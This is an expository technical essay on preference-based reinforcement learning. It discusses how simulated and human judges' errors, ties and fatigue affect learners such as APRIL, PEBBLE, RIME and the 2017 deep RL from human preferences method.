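| Criteria the learner can't observe | She hears the motor grinding, but the learner only gets position and speed | none by design | none |

Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse because in both cases the judge declines to choose. Slightly improving one option distinguishes them. A doctor who is indifferent between two treatments will choose one if it is made slightly less toxic, while a doctor who finds them incomparable still can't choose. In their survey, Wirth and colleagues define indifference as neither option being strictly preferred, which covers both cases.

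Close pairs are most common at the beginning and end of learning. Akrour and colleagues point out that early runs all look about equally bad, while late runs are all good and differ only in detail.

Their method came closest to allowing for changing standards. They let the error level δ vary between answers, partly because the task or the user's preferences might change, or because several people might take turns as the judge. But the learner still looks for one set of weights that explains every answer, and it counts old answers as much as new ones. If the judge changes her mind, the learner can only treat her earlier answers as mistakes.

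The case in the last row of the table, where the judge knows more about the state than the learner does, causes a different problem. Wirth and colleagues warn that her preferences may then violate the Markov property, and that the algorithm can no longer correctly split the utility of a run into utilities for its states. Suppose two cars drive identically, but the judge prefers one because the other has a grinding motor. The learner gets the same numbers for both, so it can't explain the preference. If the cars also differ slightly in speed, it will attribute the preference to speed.

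### Assumptions that hid these cases

Wirth and colleagues write that methods commonly ignore the randomness in the judge's answers and assume strict preferences, meaning that one of any two runs is always better. They write that strict preferences imply a total order, but this also requires transitivity. A judge who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C has a strict preference for every pair but cannot rank the three runs. When a total order exists, an algorithm can assign the runs numbers that reproduce it. Most methods with a utility function also assumed that these numbers stay the same from the first query to the last and that each is a weighted sum of the chosen features.

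From 2012 onwards, Akrour and colleagues also asked their questions in a way that made circular preferences impossible to detect. The judge compared each new run only with the best one so far. If she preferred B to A and then C to B, they never asked her to compare C with A, so every sequence of answers was compatible with some ranking. They chose this procedure because it was less demanding for a human judge, who watches one new run and remembers the best earlier one. A simulated judge stores that earlier run exactly, so the simulations also left out memory errors.

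The procedure also makes a single wrong answer more harmful, because the worse run becomes the standard for later comparisons. This happened when Akrour and colleagues judged a real robot themselves in 2013. The robot had to find another robot with its lights on. In one of the five runs, the judge's third answer favoured a trajectory in which the robot spent much less time at the target. The weight on the state "nothing in sight" rose above all the others, and the robot's next policy went wrong. The robot recovered one round later.

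In *APRIL*, Akrour and colleagues argued in 2012 that some set of weights would fit all the answers, because there were few answers and many features. The argument is sound, but it applies to any judge, even one who answers at random. Each answer requires the weights θ to satisfy θᵀΔ > 0, where Δ is the difference between the features of the two runs. If there are no more answers than features, and the differences are linearly independent, the algorithm can solve θᵀΔ = 1 for all the answers at once.

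Even with more answers than features, a fit is often possible. For n answers about runs with d features, and differences that have no special relation to one another, the share of all possible answer patterns that some set of weights can fit is

(1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ C(n − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n − 1. With 25 features, weights exist for more than 99.9% of the patterns of 30 answers, half of the patterns of 50, and fewer than a tenth of the patterns of 60. The 2014 grid world had 25 features, and the robot reached the target behaviour after about 30 answers. A judge answering at random would almost never have contradicted herself by that point, so the absence of contradictions is no evidence that a judge is consistent.

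### Counting incomparable runs as ties

When a judge couldn't choose between two runs, Fürnkranz and colleagues took the simplest approach and recorded nothing, while Busa-Fekete and colleagues gave each run half a win. In their survey, Wirth and colleagues describe the goal of Busa-Fekete and colleagues' method as finding the policy with the highest sum of winning rates against the other candidates.

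Giving incomparable policies 0.5 each and summing the scores can rank policies that the judge left unranked, and their order can depend on which other policies are in the pool. Suppose policy A treats patients gently but leaves a large tumour, while policy B is toxic but leaves a small one. The judge treats them as incomparable, so each gets 0.5 against the other. If the third candidate is A+, a slightly gentler version of A, it beats A every time and is incomparable with B. The totals are 1.5 for A+, 1 for B and 0.5 for A, which puts B above A. If the third candidate is instead B+, a slight improvement on B that is incomparable with A, the totals are 1.5 for B+, 1 for A and 0.5 for B, which puts A above B.

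A winning rate of 50% could also mean that the two policies are equally good, that they are incomparable, or that each wins half the time. A risky treatment that cures half the patients and kills the rest could score 50% against a mediocre treatment under which everyone survives. A doctor would want to know which case applies, but the race between candidates can't distinguish them, because more comparisons only confirm the 50%.

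Winning rates can form a circle even when the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose the runs of policy A are worth 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, those of B are worth 1, 6 or 8, and those of C are worth 3, 5 or 7. If the judge always prefers the higher value, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible pairings. All three policies have an average value of 5, so a utility function averaged over runs would rate them as equal. The circle here comes from comparing policies by their winning rates.

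### The judge's error level and the learner's assumption

The number of mistakes a judge makes also depends on what the learner shows her. Akrour and colleagues found this in their 2014 grid world, where they separately varied M_E, the difference in utility above which the oracle made no mistakes, and M_A, the learner's assumed value for that threshold. A higher M_E means a less competent judge, and a higher M_A means a more pessimistic learner.

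Each run on the 25-cell grid lasted 300 steps. The learner estimated the effects of its actions from 1,000 random moves, then computed policies by policy iteration, a standard method for small problems. M_A and M_E were each set to 0.25, 0.5 or 1, with M_A never below M_E. This gave six combinations, each run 21 times.

The quality of the learned policy depended mostly on the oracle's actual competence and less on how competent the learner assumed it was. For instance, Akrour and colleagues report that the robot learned faster from a competent judge it badly underestimated (M_E = 0.25, M_A = 1) than from a mediocre judge it assessed correctly (0.5 for both).

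Unexpectedly, with M_E fixed at 0.25, the oracle made more mistakes when the learner assumed a level of 1 than when it assumed 0.25. The oracle's formula and hidden utility were the same in both cases, so only the queries could have caused the difference.

The value of M that the learner assumed affected how much it inferred from each answer, but did not directly affect the rule for choosing queries. Akrour and colleagues selected each query as if the judge never erred, after proving that this lowers expected utility by at most about a twentieth of M. To see the effect on inference, take two sets of weights, one under which the preferred run is better by 0.14 and another under which it is worse by 0.14. If the learner assumes M = 0.25, one answer shifts the odds between them by about 16 to 1. If it assumes M = 1, one answer shifts the odds by only 2.4 to 1, and it takes about three such answers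 to produce a similar shift.

A learner that is pessimistic about the judge's competence improves more slowly and keeps showing poor runs. These tend to be almost equally poor, which makes the oracle more likely to choose wrongly between them. At M_E = 0.25, the oracle picks the wrong run about 6% of the time when the utilities differ by 0.14, but about 36% of the time when they differ by 0.02. The extra mistakes then slow the learner further. A learner that trusted a competent judge produced better runs with clearer differences, so the judge made fewer mistakes. Akrour and colleagues called this a cumulative advantage or disadvantage, and stressed the importance of a good start.

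A judge's error rate depends partly on the algorithm that selects the questions. The same person may answer 90% of one algorithm's questions correctly and 70% of another's. An error rate measured with one algorithm is therefore a poor predictor of the error rate with another.

Akrour and colleagues write that mistakes increased with the learner's pessimism whatever the judge's true competence, but their evidence is narrower than that claim. They plot the error frequency for only four of the six combinations, and among these, only M_E = 0.25 appears with two different assumptions. For M_E = 1, the only permitted assumption was 1, so no comparison was possible. The direct comparison therefore consists of two curves from one small task. On the cart-pole, the result after two queries didn't depend on the judge's true level or the level the learner assumed.

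The feedback loop between slow learning and oracle mistakes also depends on the formula used to simulate those mistakes. Under the ridge model, the oracle makes more mistakes on close pairs, and a slow learner produced more close pairs. A person might look more carefully when two runs are alike, which would weaken the loop, or lose interest and answer at random, which would strengthen it. The five runs on the real robot contained only one reported mistake, too few to settle the question.

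### Faulty judges in B-Pref

Researchers later tested other faults one at a time. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, objected that methods based on neural networks were still being tested with perfect oracles, and built a benchmark of simulated judges with known defects. The judges compare segments, short pieces of a trajectory lasting 25 or 50 steps. They use the formula

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp(β·R₁) / (exp(β·R₁) + exp(β·R₂)), where R = Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ·r(t)

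Here r(t) is the true reward at step t, H is the length of the segment, β measures how reliably the judge picks the higher total, and γ reduces the weight of earlier steps. The benchmark has six judges:

- *Oracle* always picks the segment with the higher sum of rewards.
- *Stoc* answers at random according to the formula, with β = 1 and γ = 1.
- *Mistake* works like the oracle but reverses its answer with a probability of ε = 0.1.
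- *Skip* gives no answer if both sums are below a threshold.
- *Equal* declares a tie if the two sums differ by less than a threshold.
- *Myopic* uses γ = 0.9 and always picks the higher weighted sum.

The thresholds for Skip and Equal are a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over a segment. If the policy earns 600 in an episode of 1,000 steps, a 50-step segment is worth 30 on average and the threshold is 3. The threshold rises as the policy improves, so the Equal judge marks more pairs as ties. The Myopic judge gives about 65% of the weight to the last ten steps of a 50-step segment and 7% to the first half.

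These judges cover random slips, errors on close pairs, indifference and greater attention to the end of a segment. The Skip judge discards a query because both segments are bad, so it doesn't model a person who finds two runs incomparable because they serve different goals. The benchmark has no judge with circular preferences, changing goals or hidden criteria. Each judge has only one fault, which isolates that fault's effect, but a tired person might slip, forget the beginning and call close pairs ties in the same session.

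Lee and colleagues used four tasks. In two, a simulated robot with two or four legs had to walk, and in the others a robot arm had to press a button or sweep an object into a hole. They tested two learners, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, ten times each. PEBBLE first explores without feedback, so that its early queries show varied behaviour, and it recalculates the rewards of all its stored experience whenever its reward model changes. PrefPPO reimplements Christiano and colleagues' 2017 deep learning method.

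Both learners did fairly well when the answers were correct, including ties and skipped queries, but often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc judges. On the four-legged robot, the Equal and Skip judges were more useful than the perfect oracle. A tie shows that two segments are nearly the same, whereas the oracle has to pick a winner however small the difference. Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, a common remedy for wrong answers that trains the learner toward 95% confidence in each answer instead of 100%, but it barely helped.

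Lee and colleagues show the losses from each fault in charts. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives numbers for PEBBLE. It repeated most of the tests, added higher error rates and replaced the sweeping task with a hammering task. The walking scores are returns with a maximum of 1,000, and the others are success rates. All scores are averages of five runs.

| Judge | Two-legged walker | Four-legged walker | Button | Hammer |
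|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Equal | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| Mistake, 10% wrong | 749 | 292 | 93% | 37% |
| Mistake, 20% wrong | 490 | 171 | 22% | 20% |
| Mistake, 30% wrong | 230 | 125 | 18% | 16% |

Reversing one answer in ten cut the four-legged walker's score by more than half and the two-legged walker's by about 15%. Performance on the button task barely fell at 10% but collapsed at 20%. These losses are approximate, because the Mistake rows come from a separate experiment and Cheng and colleagues don't report how many answers the other four rows used. The advantage of Equal and Skip over the oracle is also uncertain. On the four-legged walker, the oracle's five runs had a standard deviation of 194, which is larger than the difference.

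The Myopic judge did little harm, probably because it still uses the true reward for every state and only gives later steps more weight. When segments can start anywhere in a run, a state that matters will sometimes fall near the end of a segment. A judge who watched whole runs and remembered only the last few seconds would be a bigger problem, since the beginning of a run would never count.

B-Pref also compared ways of choosing queries. On the four-legged walker, Lee and colleagues got the best results by asking about the pairs on which the learner was most uncertain. The Equal judge declared more ties with this method than with the others, yet the policies were better. A person, though, is most likely to make mistakes on near-ties, which are also the pairs whose answers help the learner most.

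### Filtering out wrong answers

Can a learner recognise the wrong answers and ignore them? Cheng and colleagues built their algorithm, RIME, on an observation from other areas of deep learning: a neural network learns general patterns first and memorises exceptions later. Early in training, an answer that the network finds very surprising is therefore more likely to be wrong. RIME extends PEBBLE as follows:

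1. For each stored answer, compute the probability P that the current reward model gives to it.
2. Keep the answer if −ln P is below a threshold.
3. Reverse the answer if −ln P is above 3·ln(10), which means that P is less than one in a thousand.
4. Ignore the answers in between, and train the reward model on the rest.

The threshold in step 2 is

−ln ρ + 0.5·ρ + β·s

where ρ is the largest mismatch among the answers trusted in the previous update, s is the standard deviation of the mismatches, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training. This makes the filter lenient at first, when new behaviour makes even correct answers surprising. By the end, the threshold was 0.97 for the two-legged walker and 0.71 for the button. RIME then kept only answers to which it gave a probability of at least 38% and 49% respectively.

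A filter like this needs a sensible reward model from the start, so Cheng and colleagues trained the model during the exploration phase to predict how unfamiliar each state was. This also reduced a drop in PEBBLE's performance when it switched from exploring to learning from answers.

Averaged over five error rates from 10% to 30%, RIME beat PEBBLE on five of six tasks and tied on the sixth, which involved a running robot. But the learners also received more answers at the higher error rates. The next table separates the two effects by keeping the error rate at 30%.

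| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 500 | 230 | 493 |
| | 1,000 | 431 | 741 |
| Four-legged walker | 2,000 | 125 | 117 |
| | 4,000 | 165 | 301 |
| Button | 10,000 | 18% | 39% |
| | 20,000 | 22% | 80% |
| Hammer | 20,000 | 16% | 2% |

With the smaller number of answers, RIME was no better than PEBBLE on the four-legged walker and worse on the hammer. Doubling the number of answers helped RIME much more than PEBBLE on all three tasks for which both figures are available. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs more feedback as the error rate rises.

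Information theory suggests why. If a judge reverses her answers at random with probability ε, each answer carries at most

1 + ε·log₂ ε + (1 − ε)·log₂(1 − ε) bits

Each answer provides at most 0.53 bits of information at an error rate of 10%, 0.28 at 20%, 0.12 at 30% and 0.03 at 40%. Matching the information from 1,000 perfect answers would therefore take at least 1,900 answers at 10%, 8,400 at 30% and about 34,000 at 40%, however the answers are filtered.

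A simpler filter, which discards a fixed share of the answers, starting with the largest mismatches, did nearly as well on some tasks. At an error rate of 30%, it reached a success rate of 74% on the button task, compared with 80% for RIME, and scored 295 on the four-legged walker, compared with 301. But Cheng and colleagues had set it to discard up to 30% of the answers, which matched the true error rate. Nobody would know that rate in advance if a person gave the answers. RIME had to find its threshold without knowing the error rate, though it has several other settings that need tuning.

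Cheng and colleagues also looked for the point at which RIME fails. With 1,000 answers, the two-legged walker scored 647 when 35% of the answers were wrong, 498 at 40% and 164 at 45%. Increasing the number of answers to 10,000 raised the score at 45% only to 313. At 50%, the answers are random, yet the walker still scored 217 with 10,000 of them. Since the walker can score about 200 without useful feedback, the score of 164 is a complete failure.

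### Errors that follow a pattern

The wrong answers in the Mistake tests were independent of one another and of what the segments showed, so they cancel out over many answers. If a judge is wrong 30% of the time at random, the majority of 25 answers to the same question is right about 98% of the time. But if a judge always prefers the run that looks faster, all 25 answers are wrong whenever that run is worse.

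Filtering answers may make a consistent bias worse. RIME treats answers as suspect when they conflict with what the network has learned so far, and a consistent bias is a general pattern, which a network learns early. If most answers share the bias, the correct ones conflict with what the network has learned, and RIME ignores or reverses them. The Myopic judge is the only one in these tests that consistently picks the wrong segment in some pairs, and its bias is mild. On the two-legged walker, RIME scored 952 with the Myopic judge and 959 with the oracle.

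More data does not remove a systematic error. Wirth's chess program undervalued material even after learning from millions of preferences, because annotators mostly marked interesting positions. To correct this, he had to know enough chess to recognise what was missing.

One test suggests that people's disagreements with an oracle are not random either. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 100 answers. Nearly 40% of the students' answers disagreed with a reward that experts had designed for the task, yet the robot, trained with RIME, learned to do several backflips in a row. If the disagreements had been random reversals, the 100 answers would have contained only about three bits of information, enough to pick one option out of eight.

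Most of the disagreements may have been about pairs of almost equally good segments, where a wrong answer does little harm. Or the students and the experts may have had different ideas of a good backflip, in which case some of the 40% were not errors. The error rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because every departure from the designed reward counts as a mistake. Cheng and colleagues call for simulated judges whose errors are more like people's.

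## Human effort and the few early studies with people

Most papers measured human effort by the number of queries. That works for a simulated oracle, which answers every query in a negligible amount of time. A person's time also depends on what she has to watch, wait for and prepare. A rough formula for it is

T = S + R·(v + p) + n·(w + a)

S is the set-up time, R is the number of runs shown, v is the time to watch one run, and p is the time to return the robot to its starting point. The wait while the algorithm chooses the next run is w, the judge's decision time is a, and the number of answers is n, which is the only one of these quantities that a query count gives.

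The other terms vary a lot between tasks. *Learning with the human in the loop* (Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer, 2015) gives two examples from outside reinforcement learning in which a person's judgment replaced a formula. Herdy and colleagues used it to improve a coffee blend in 1996, and Brochu and colleagues used it to improve computer-generated images in 2007. A person can compare two images at a glance, but coffee has to be brewed before it can be compared, and a taster can drink only a limited amount.

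### Watching fifteen bicycle rides

In the 2014 bicycle task, Akrour and colleagues needed 15 queries on average, and a ride could last 30,000 steps. Each query set one new ride against the best so far, so 15 queries required 16 rides, including the first. If every ride had lasted to the end, the judge would have had to watch

16 × 30,000 = 480,000 steps

Akrour and colleagues don't give the simulator's time step. Assuming it was a hundredth of a second, a full ride lasted five minutes and all 16 took 80 minutes. If the step was twice as long, they took 160 minutes.

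This is an upper limit, because most bicycles either fell within 300 steps, which would take at most three seconds to watch, or stayed up to the end. The table shows how the viewing time for 15 queries depends on the number of successful rides, again with a step of a hundredth of a second. The last column is for a judge who sees two new rides per query.

| Rides that stay up | One new ride per query (16 rides) | Two new rides per query (30 rides) |
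|---|---|---|
| All | 80 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Half | 40 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Only one | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |

Playing the rides at ten times the normal speed would cut the viewing time from 80 minutes to eight. But Akrour and colleagues scored each ride by the bicycle's squared lean, averaged over the whole ride, so a person would have to judge more than whether the bicycle stays up. A program can average 30,000 angles exactly, but a person would have to notice that one bicycle leaned by 2° on average and another by 3°, after watching them five minutes apart.

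In *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, Sebag (2013) acknowledged that the expert has to watch the robot's demonstrations and that long ones are boring. The finding that about 15 comparisons could replace one demonstration doesn't show which takes a person less time, because the demonstration in those experiments was the best of 1,000 trajectories.

### Short snippets

Wilson and colleagues needed about 20 queries, each showing their simulated expert two bicycle snippets of 300 steps. The snippets total about 12,000 steps, or two minutes at the same assumed time step. This was about five more queries than Akrour and colleagues used, but a person could have watched all the snippets in a fortieth of the maximum time needed to watch Akrour's full rides, or about a third of the time needed if only one of those rides stayed upright.

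A snippet may end with the bicycle leaning, before it's clear whether the rider will recover. The judge then has to predict the outcome, which takes more thought and knowledge of bicycles. Akrour and colleagues point out that Wilson's method assumes people can compare such partial behaviours. They also admit that the long demonstrations in their own 2012 method made ranking errors more likely. The comparisons of single states that Zucker and colleagues used in 2010 are an extreme case, because the judge sees almost no behaviour and has to predict the rest.

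Another approach was to collect feedback while the robot was moving. In TAMER, a system by Knox and colleagues, a person evaluates the robot's latest actions. People take a moment to react, so the algorithm has to spread each evaluation over the last few actions. Giving feedback live saves a separate viewing, but the person has to pay attention throughout.

Akrour and colleagues hoped to keep long runs and ask more specific questions about them. A user who dislikes a long run usually objects to one or two parts of it, so they suggested that the robot could identify the parts and ask, for example, whether the user disliked its dancing or its running. They left this to future work.

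### Comparing a run with a remembered one

Akrour and colleagues roughly halved the number of runs a judge must watch by showing only one new run per query. The judge watches n + 1 runs to give n answers, instead of 2n.

Requiring every query to include the best run so far may make queries less informative, because the most informative pair need not include that run. If the judge makes no errors, an algorithm can pick the run with the highest expected utility, then the most useful run to compare it with, and get a pair worth at least 75% as much as the best possible pair. A pair's worth here is the expected utility of the run the robot chooses after the answer. The best run so far should be close to the algorithm's first pick, though the guarantee doesn't strictly cover it.

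Sixteen rides are enough for 15 queries if each new ride is compared with the best one remembered so far, but for only eight if each query uses two new rides. Queries with two new rides would therefore have to be much more informative to save time.

However, the judge has to remember the best run accurately. If the sixth of the five-minute rides is still the best when the twelfth ends, she has to compare the twelfth with a ride she saw half an hour earlier. She could watch the old ride again, but that would cancel the saving. On a physical robot, someone would also have to film the ride. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag note in *On-board Robot Interactive Training* that a real robot can hardly reproduce a trajectory, even from the same starting point.

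### Waiting, hard questions and fatigue

In the bicycle task, a person using the Bayesian version of the 2016 method by Wirth and colleagues would have waited a total of 43 to 65 minutes for the algorithm to refit its utility function after each of 26 answers. The linear programming version would have involved almost no waiting, so by this measure it was far better for a human judge, even where the two versions needed similar numbers of queries.

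Hard questions take longer to answer and provide less information. If a judge is right 90% of the time on easy pairs and 60% of the time on hard ones, it takes about 18 hard questions to get as much information as one easy question provides.

Akrour and colleagues expected users to lose motivation when shown a series of equally useless runs. A user who gets little in return for her answers may start answering carelessly. The simulated judges could not imitate this, because their error rate depended on the pair of runs and not on how long the session had lasted. Sebag and colleagues noted that their simulated expert showed no psychological effects. They also listed traits that the noise models lack: people adapt, they are kind, and they often form their preferences only when asked. A kind judge might, for example, prefer the newer run because the robot seems to be trying.

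Hard comparisons are still a problem for newer methods. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2026) report in *PB²* that existing methods do substantially worse when judges make errors on similar trajectories. Their method keeps a population of different policies so that its queries show behaviours that are easy to tell apart.

### Six answers for an e-puck robot

In 2013, Akrour and colleagues themselves judged the behavior of a real robot, an e-puck, which is small and wheeled and has a low-resolution camera. It had to drive up to a second, stationary robot. The long-term aim was to have swarm robots dock with each other.

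The e-puck robot followed a policy for 80 time steps. The judge then triggered its front sensors if the run was better than the best so far, or its back sensors if it was worse, and put the robot back at its starting point. *On-board Robot Interactive Training* describes a third answer, given with the side sensors, for runs that were neither better nor worse. Akrour and colleagues added this answer because two runs were sometimes equally bad.

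The learner treated such a tie as two contradictory answers, one in each direction. This multiplies the probability of a set of weights by

P·(1 − P)

where P is the chance, under the ridge model, that a judge with those weights prefers the new run. With M = ½, which they used for the e-puck, the factor is 0.25 for weights that rate the runs equally and 0.07 for weights that put them 0.25 apart. It is zero for weights that put them ½ or more apart. A tie is therefore informative if the judge means it. But if she reports a tie out of boredom when the runs are very different, the learner rules out her true preferences for good.

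The experimenters trained the robot five times and measured the share of time it spent in the goal state. In all five runs, the robot had a policy that reached the target after the experimenter had given five answers, although *On-board Robot Interactive Training* reports that about six were needed. Akrour and colleagues call the task easy because the robot could reach the target without losing sight of it.

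The camera took four images per second. If the robot took one step per image, a run lasted 20 seconds, and the seven runs needed for six answers lasted 140 seconds in total. The judge probably worked for a few minutes. Akrour and colleagues report that showing the runs took almost all of the learning time if the robot already had a model of how its actions changed its state.

Building the transition model took a lot of work. Akrour and colleagues reduced the camera image by hand to 16 states: five distances to the target combined with three directions, plus one state for "nothing in sight". They also defined five actions, such as moving forward for three steps. The model needed the probabilities of the next state for each of the 80 combinations of state and action.

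About 153 billion (5¹⁶) policies assign one action to each state, so picking one takes about 37 bits. Six answers with three options each provide at most 9.5 bits. Many policies would have reached the target, so the robot didn't need all 37 bits. But six answers were enough partly because the robot's designers had already given it a good description of the task.

An example with invented times shows how much this can matter in the formula for T. If a run takes 20 seconds, a reset 10 and a decision 5, with no waiting, then seven runs and six answers take four minutes. If the set-up takes four hours, the session with the judge is less than 2% of the total, and an algorithm that needed half as many answers would save about two minutes. The set-up can still be worthwhile if many people train the same robot for different tasks.

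The experiment showed that a person can train a physical robot with a few comparisons. It is weaker evidence about ordinary users, because the judges had designed the algorithm and knew that it registered only the time spent in each of 16 states. They could therefore ignore everything else about a run. According to Riad Akrour's staff profile at the Intelligent Autonomous Systems group, the research was meant to let "uninitiated users" teach robots new tasks.

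The judges' error rate is also uncertain. Akrour and colleagues report one mistake in about 30 answers (six in each of five sessions), which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 17%. They found the mistake in the logs while looking for the cause of a drop in performance, so they could have missed errors that did not visibly reduce performance.

### The unknown judge of the Nao robot

It is unclear whether the 2014 experiment with the Nao robot also had a human judge. Akrour and colleagues report 10 queries for the smaller task and 24 for the larger, while Sebag and colleagues report 12 and 25. Neither the paper nor the slides say who compared the runs.

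Several details suggest that a person judged the Nao's runs. The paper gives the simulated judge's error level for the grid world, the cart-pole and the bicycle, but not for the Nao. It also concludes that the Nao experiment confirms it is feasible to teach simple behaviours within minutes, which would be an odd conclusion if a program had given the answers. On their poster, Akrour and colleagues put this experiment under the heading "Training in-situ" and write that "all experts (and us) made mistakes". This may mean that other people judged runs too, but the poster doesn't identify them or the robot they trained.

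On the other hand, the target was a single known state, so a program could easily have answered the queries. The Nao graph shows "true utility", as do the graphs for the simulated judges. This doesn't prove that the Nao's judge was simulated, because the e-puck graph shows "true reward" and its judges were people.

The Nao results therefore can't count as evidence about human judges, but they show that a robot with a small set of states needed few comparisons. If a person answered the queries, she also had to wait for the computer, which took about a minute per query when there were ten.

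### Corrections, ratings and handovers

Jain and colleagues planned paths for a robot arm. According to Akrour and colleagues, the user could either reorder the paths the robot suggested or improve one of them directly. The approach comes from co-active learning, in which the user only has to improve the machine's proposal slightly. The basic version of the algorithm adds Δ to the weights, with the user's path as the preferred one.

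In the example of the glass and the laptop, suppose the user moves the path 10 cm further from the laptop and reduces the tilt by 10°, which makes the movement 5 seconds slower. If all the weights start at zero, they become 1 for distance, −1 for tilt and 0.5 for time. After this one correction, the weights for distance and tilt have the right sign, but the weight for time wrongly rewards slower movements, and a later correction has to fix it.

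If users could only compare paths, the algorithm would have had to generate the improved path before they could prefer it. Akrour and colleagues see avoiding this as the main advantage of Jain's approach, because the person does the exploring and the robot is less likely to get stuck with a mediocre solution. They also rank writing a reward as the kind of help that takes the most expertise, followed by demonstrating the behaviour, correcting it and comparing two runs.

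Corrections also require a policy that people can understand. Akrour (2024), in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, illustrates this with later work by Jain and colleagues, where the policy is a list of waypoints that a user can easily move. Nobody could correct the bicycle policy's 210 weights this way.

The 20 rounds of feedback in Jain's experiments therefore take a different amount of work from 20 comparisons. Jain and colleagues also used 2,100 trajectories that an expert had scored. At an assumed ten seconds per trajectory, the scoring would take almost six hours. The scores can be reused to test many algorithms, but they reflect the expert's taste, and other users may want something else.

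The handover experiment by Kupcsik and colleagues came closest to the situations where preference learning seems most useful. Someone who takes a bottle from a robot arm can feel whether the arm lets go too late or resists too much. That feeling is hard to express as a reward and also hard to simulate, so an oracle would be a poor substitute for a person. The 80 policy updates are not a count of comparisons, because people could also give ratings. Wirth and colleagues wrote in their survey that learning how to combine comparisons and ratings would require more experiments with human subjects.

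A count of preferences can also exaggerate the work people did. If someone gives each of 20 dialogues a different rating, a conversion like Sugiyama and colleagues' produces 190 preferences (20 × 19 / 2). The millions of chess preferences came about in a similar way.

### Checking a judge against herself and others

An experimenter can estimate a person's error rate without knowing the right answers, by asking some questions twice. If she makes independent errors with probability ε, she gives the same answer both times with probability

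q = (1 − ε)² + ε²

An error rate of 10% gives q = 0.82. Solving for the error rate gives ε = (1 − √(2q − 1)) / 2, provided that she is right more often than not. This estimate of ε will be too low if she remembers her first answer and repeats it, or makes the same mistake both times.

Asking two people the same questions can reveal differences in taste. If they have the same preferences and each has an error rate of 10%, they should agree about 82% of the time, which is also how often each should repeat her own answers. If each does repeat her own answers 82% of the time but they agree on only 65% of the questions, random errors can't explain the gap.

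Akrour and colleagues report neither check for the e-puck, and they do not say how long an answer took. They never asked the same question twice, since each query involved a new run. Even if they had, six answers would have been far too few to measure the judge's consistency. With 100 repeated questions, the 95% margin of error around a repeat rate of 82% is still about 7.5 percentage points either way. Measuring consistency this precisely would take many times more questions than the robot needed to learn its task.

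## What changed in 2017, and how people compare with simulated oracles

In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and Atari game players from comparisons, without hand-designed features. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) write in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that they followed the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues in 2012 and 2014, and asked for comparisons much as Wilson and colleagues had. But they replaced the linear utility function with a deep neural network and used a deep reinforcement learning algorithm to train the policy. Most of their judges were contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm.

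### A reward for every time step

The reward network takes the observation o and the action a from one time step and outputs a number, r̂(o, a). A segment's score is the sum of these numbers over its steps. The logistic model, at a temperature of 1, converts the difference between two segments' scores into the predicted probability P that the judge prefers one to the other. Training reduces the sum of −ln P over the judge's choices. A tie counts as half a choice for each segment, and the algorithm discards pairs that the judge couldn't compare.

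Suppose the judge prefers a segment to which the network gives a total reward of 1 over one to which it gives 2. P is then 0.27. The training step raises the reward of every time step in the preferred segment and lowers that of every time step in the other, in proportion to 1 − P = 0.73. In Pong, a segment in which the player wins a point also contains a second of ordinary play, which at first gets the same increase. But ordinary play is about as common in rejected segments, so over many answers its increases and decreases roughly cancel, while the increases for winning a point remain. The network thus learns a reward for single time steps, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use.

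For the robots, the network had two layers of 64 units. For the Atari games, its input was the last four screen images at 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. The layer sizes imply at least 64,000 weights. By the counting formula for linear utilities, finding that many weights would take over 200,000 answers, but people gave only 5,500 per game. The answers therefore can't have determined the weights, and Christiano and colleagues took several precautions against fitting accidental patterns:

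- They averaged three networks, each trained on its own random resample of the answers.
- They held back about 37% of the answers from each network as a check, and adjusted the penalty on large weights to keep the error on these answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training error.
- They assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time.

The last assumption, that 10% of answers are random, changes the probability to 0.9·P + 0.05. A random answer is right half the time, so the assumed error rate on even the clearest pair is 5%. A single mistaken answer can add at most −ln 0.05, or about 3, to the training error, however obvious the right answer was. Under the ridge model of Akrour and colleagues, the same mistake could permanently rule out the true utility function. The 10% figure was assumed rather than measured from the contractors' errors.

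### Training the policy while the answers arrive

Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The policy acted in the simulator, and the reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to increase the predicted reward.
2. A program cut short clips from the resulting runs and sent pairs of them to the judge.
3. The reward networks trained on the answers collected so far and supplied the rewards for the first process.

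The robots learned by *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO), and the Atari players by a version of A3C. Both are policy gradient methods, which calculate how to change all the network's weights at once to make the better actions more likely. The evolutionary searches of 2011 to 2014 had to find such changes by running one variant of the policy after another. TRPO also limits how far the policy can move in one update, much like the relative entropy policy search of 2016, as Wirth and colleagues note in their survey. The Atari policies had well over a million weights, while the survey's rule of thumb for direct policy search was fewer than a hundred.

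The timing of the queries strongly affected what the network learned. A quarter of the robot comparisons showed clips from an untrained policy, and the rest followed at a decreasing rate as the policy improved. When Christiano and colleagues instead asked all the queries at the start, the network learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so the rallies went on forever. The judge could not correct this behavior because it did not appear in the early clips.

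To choose queries, the algorithm drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three reward networks disagreed most. In some tasks, this did worse than picking pairs at random.

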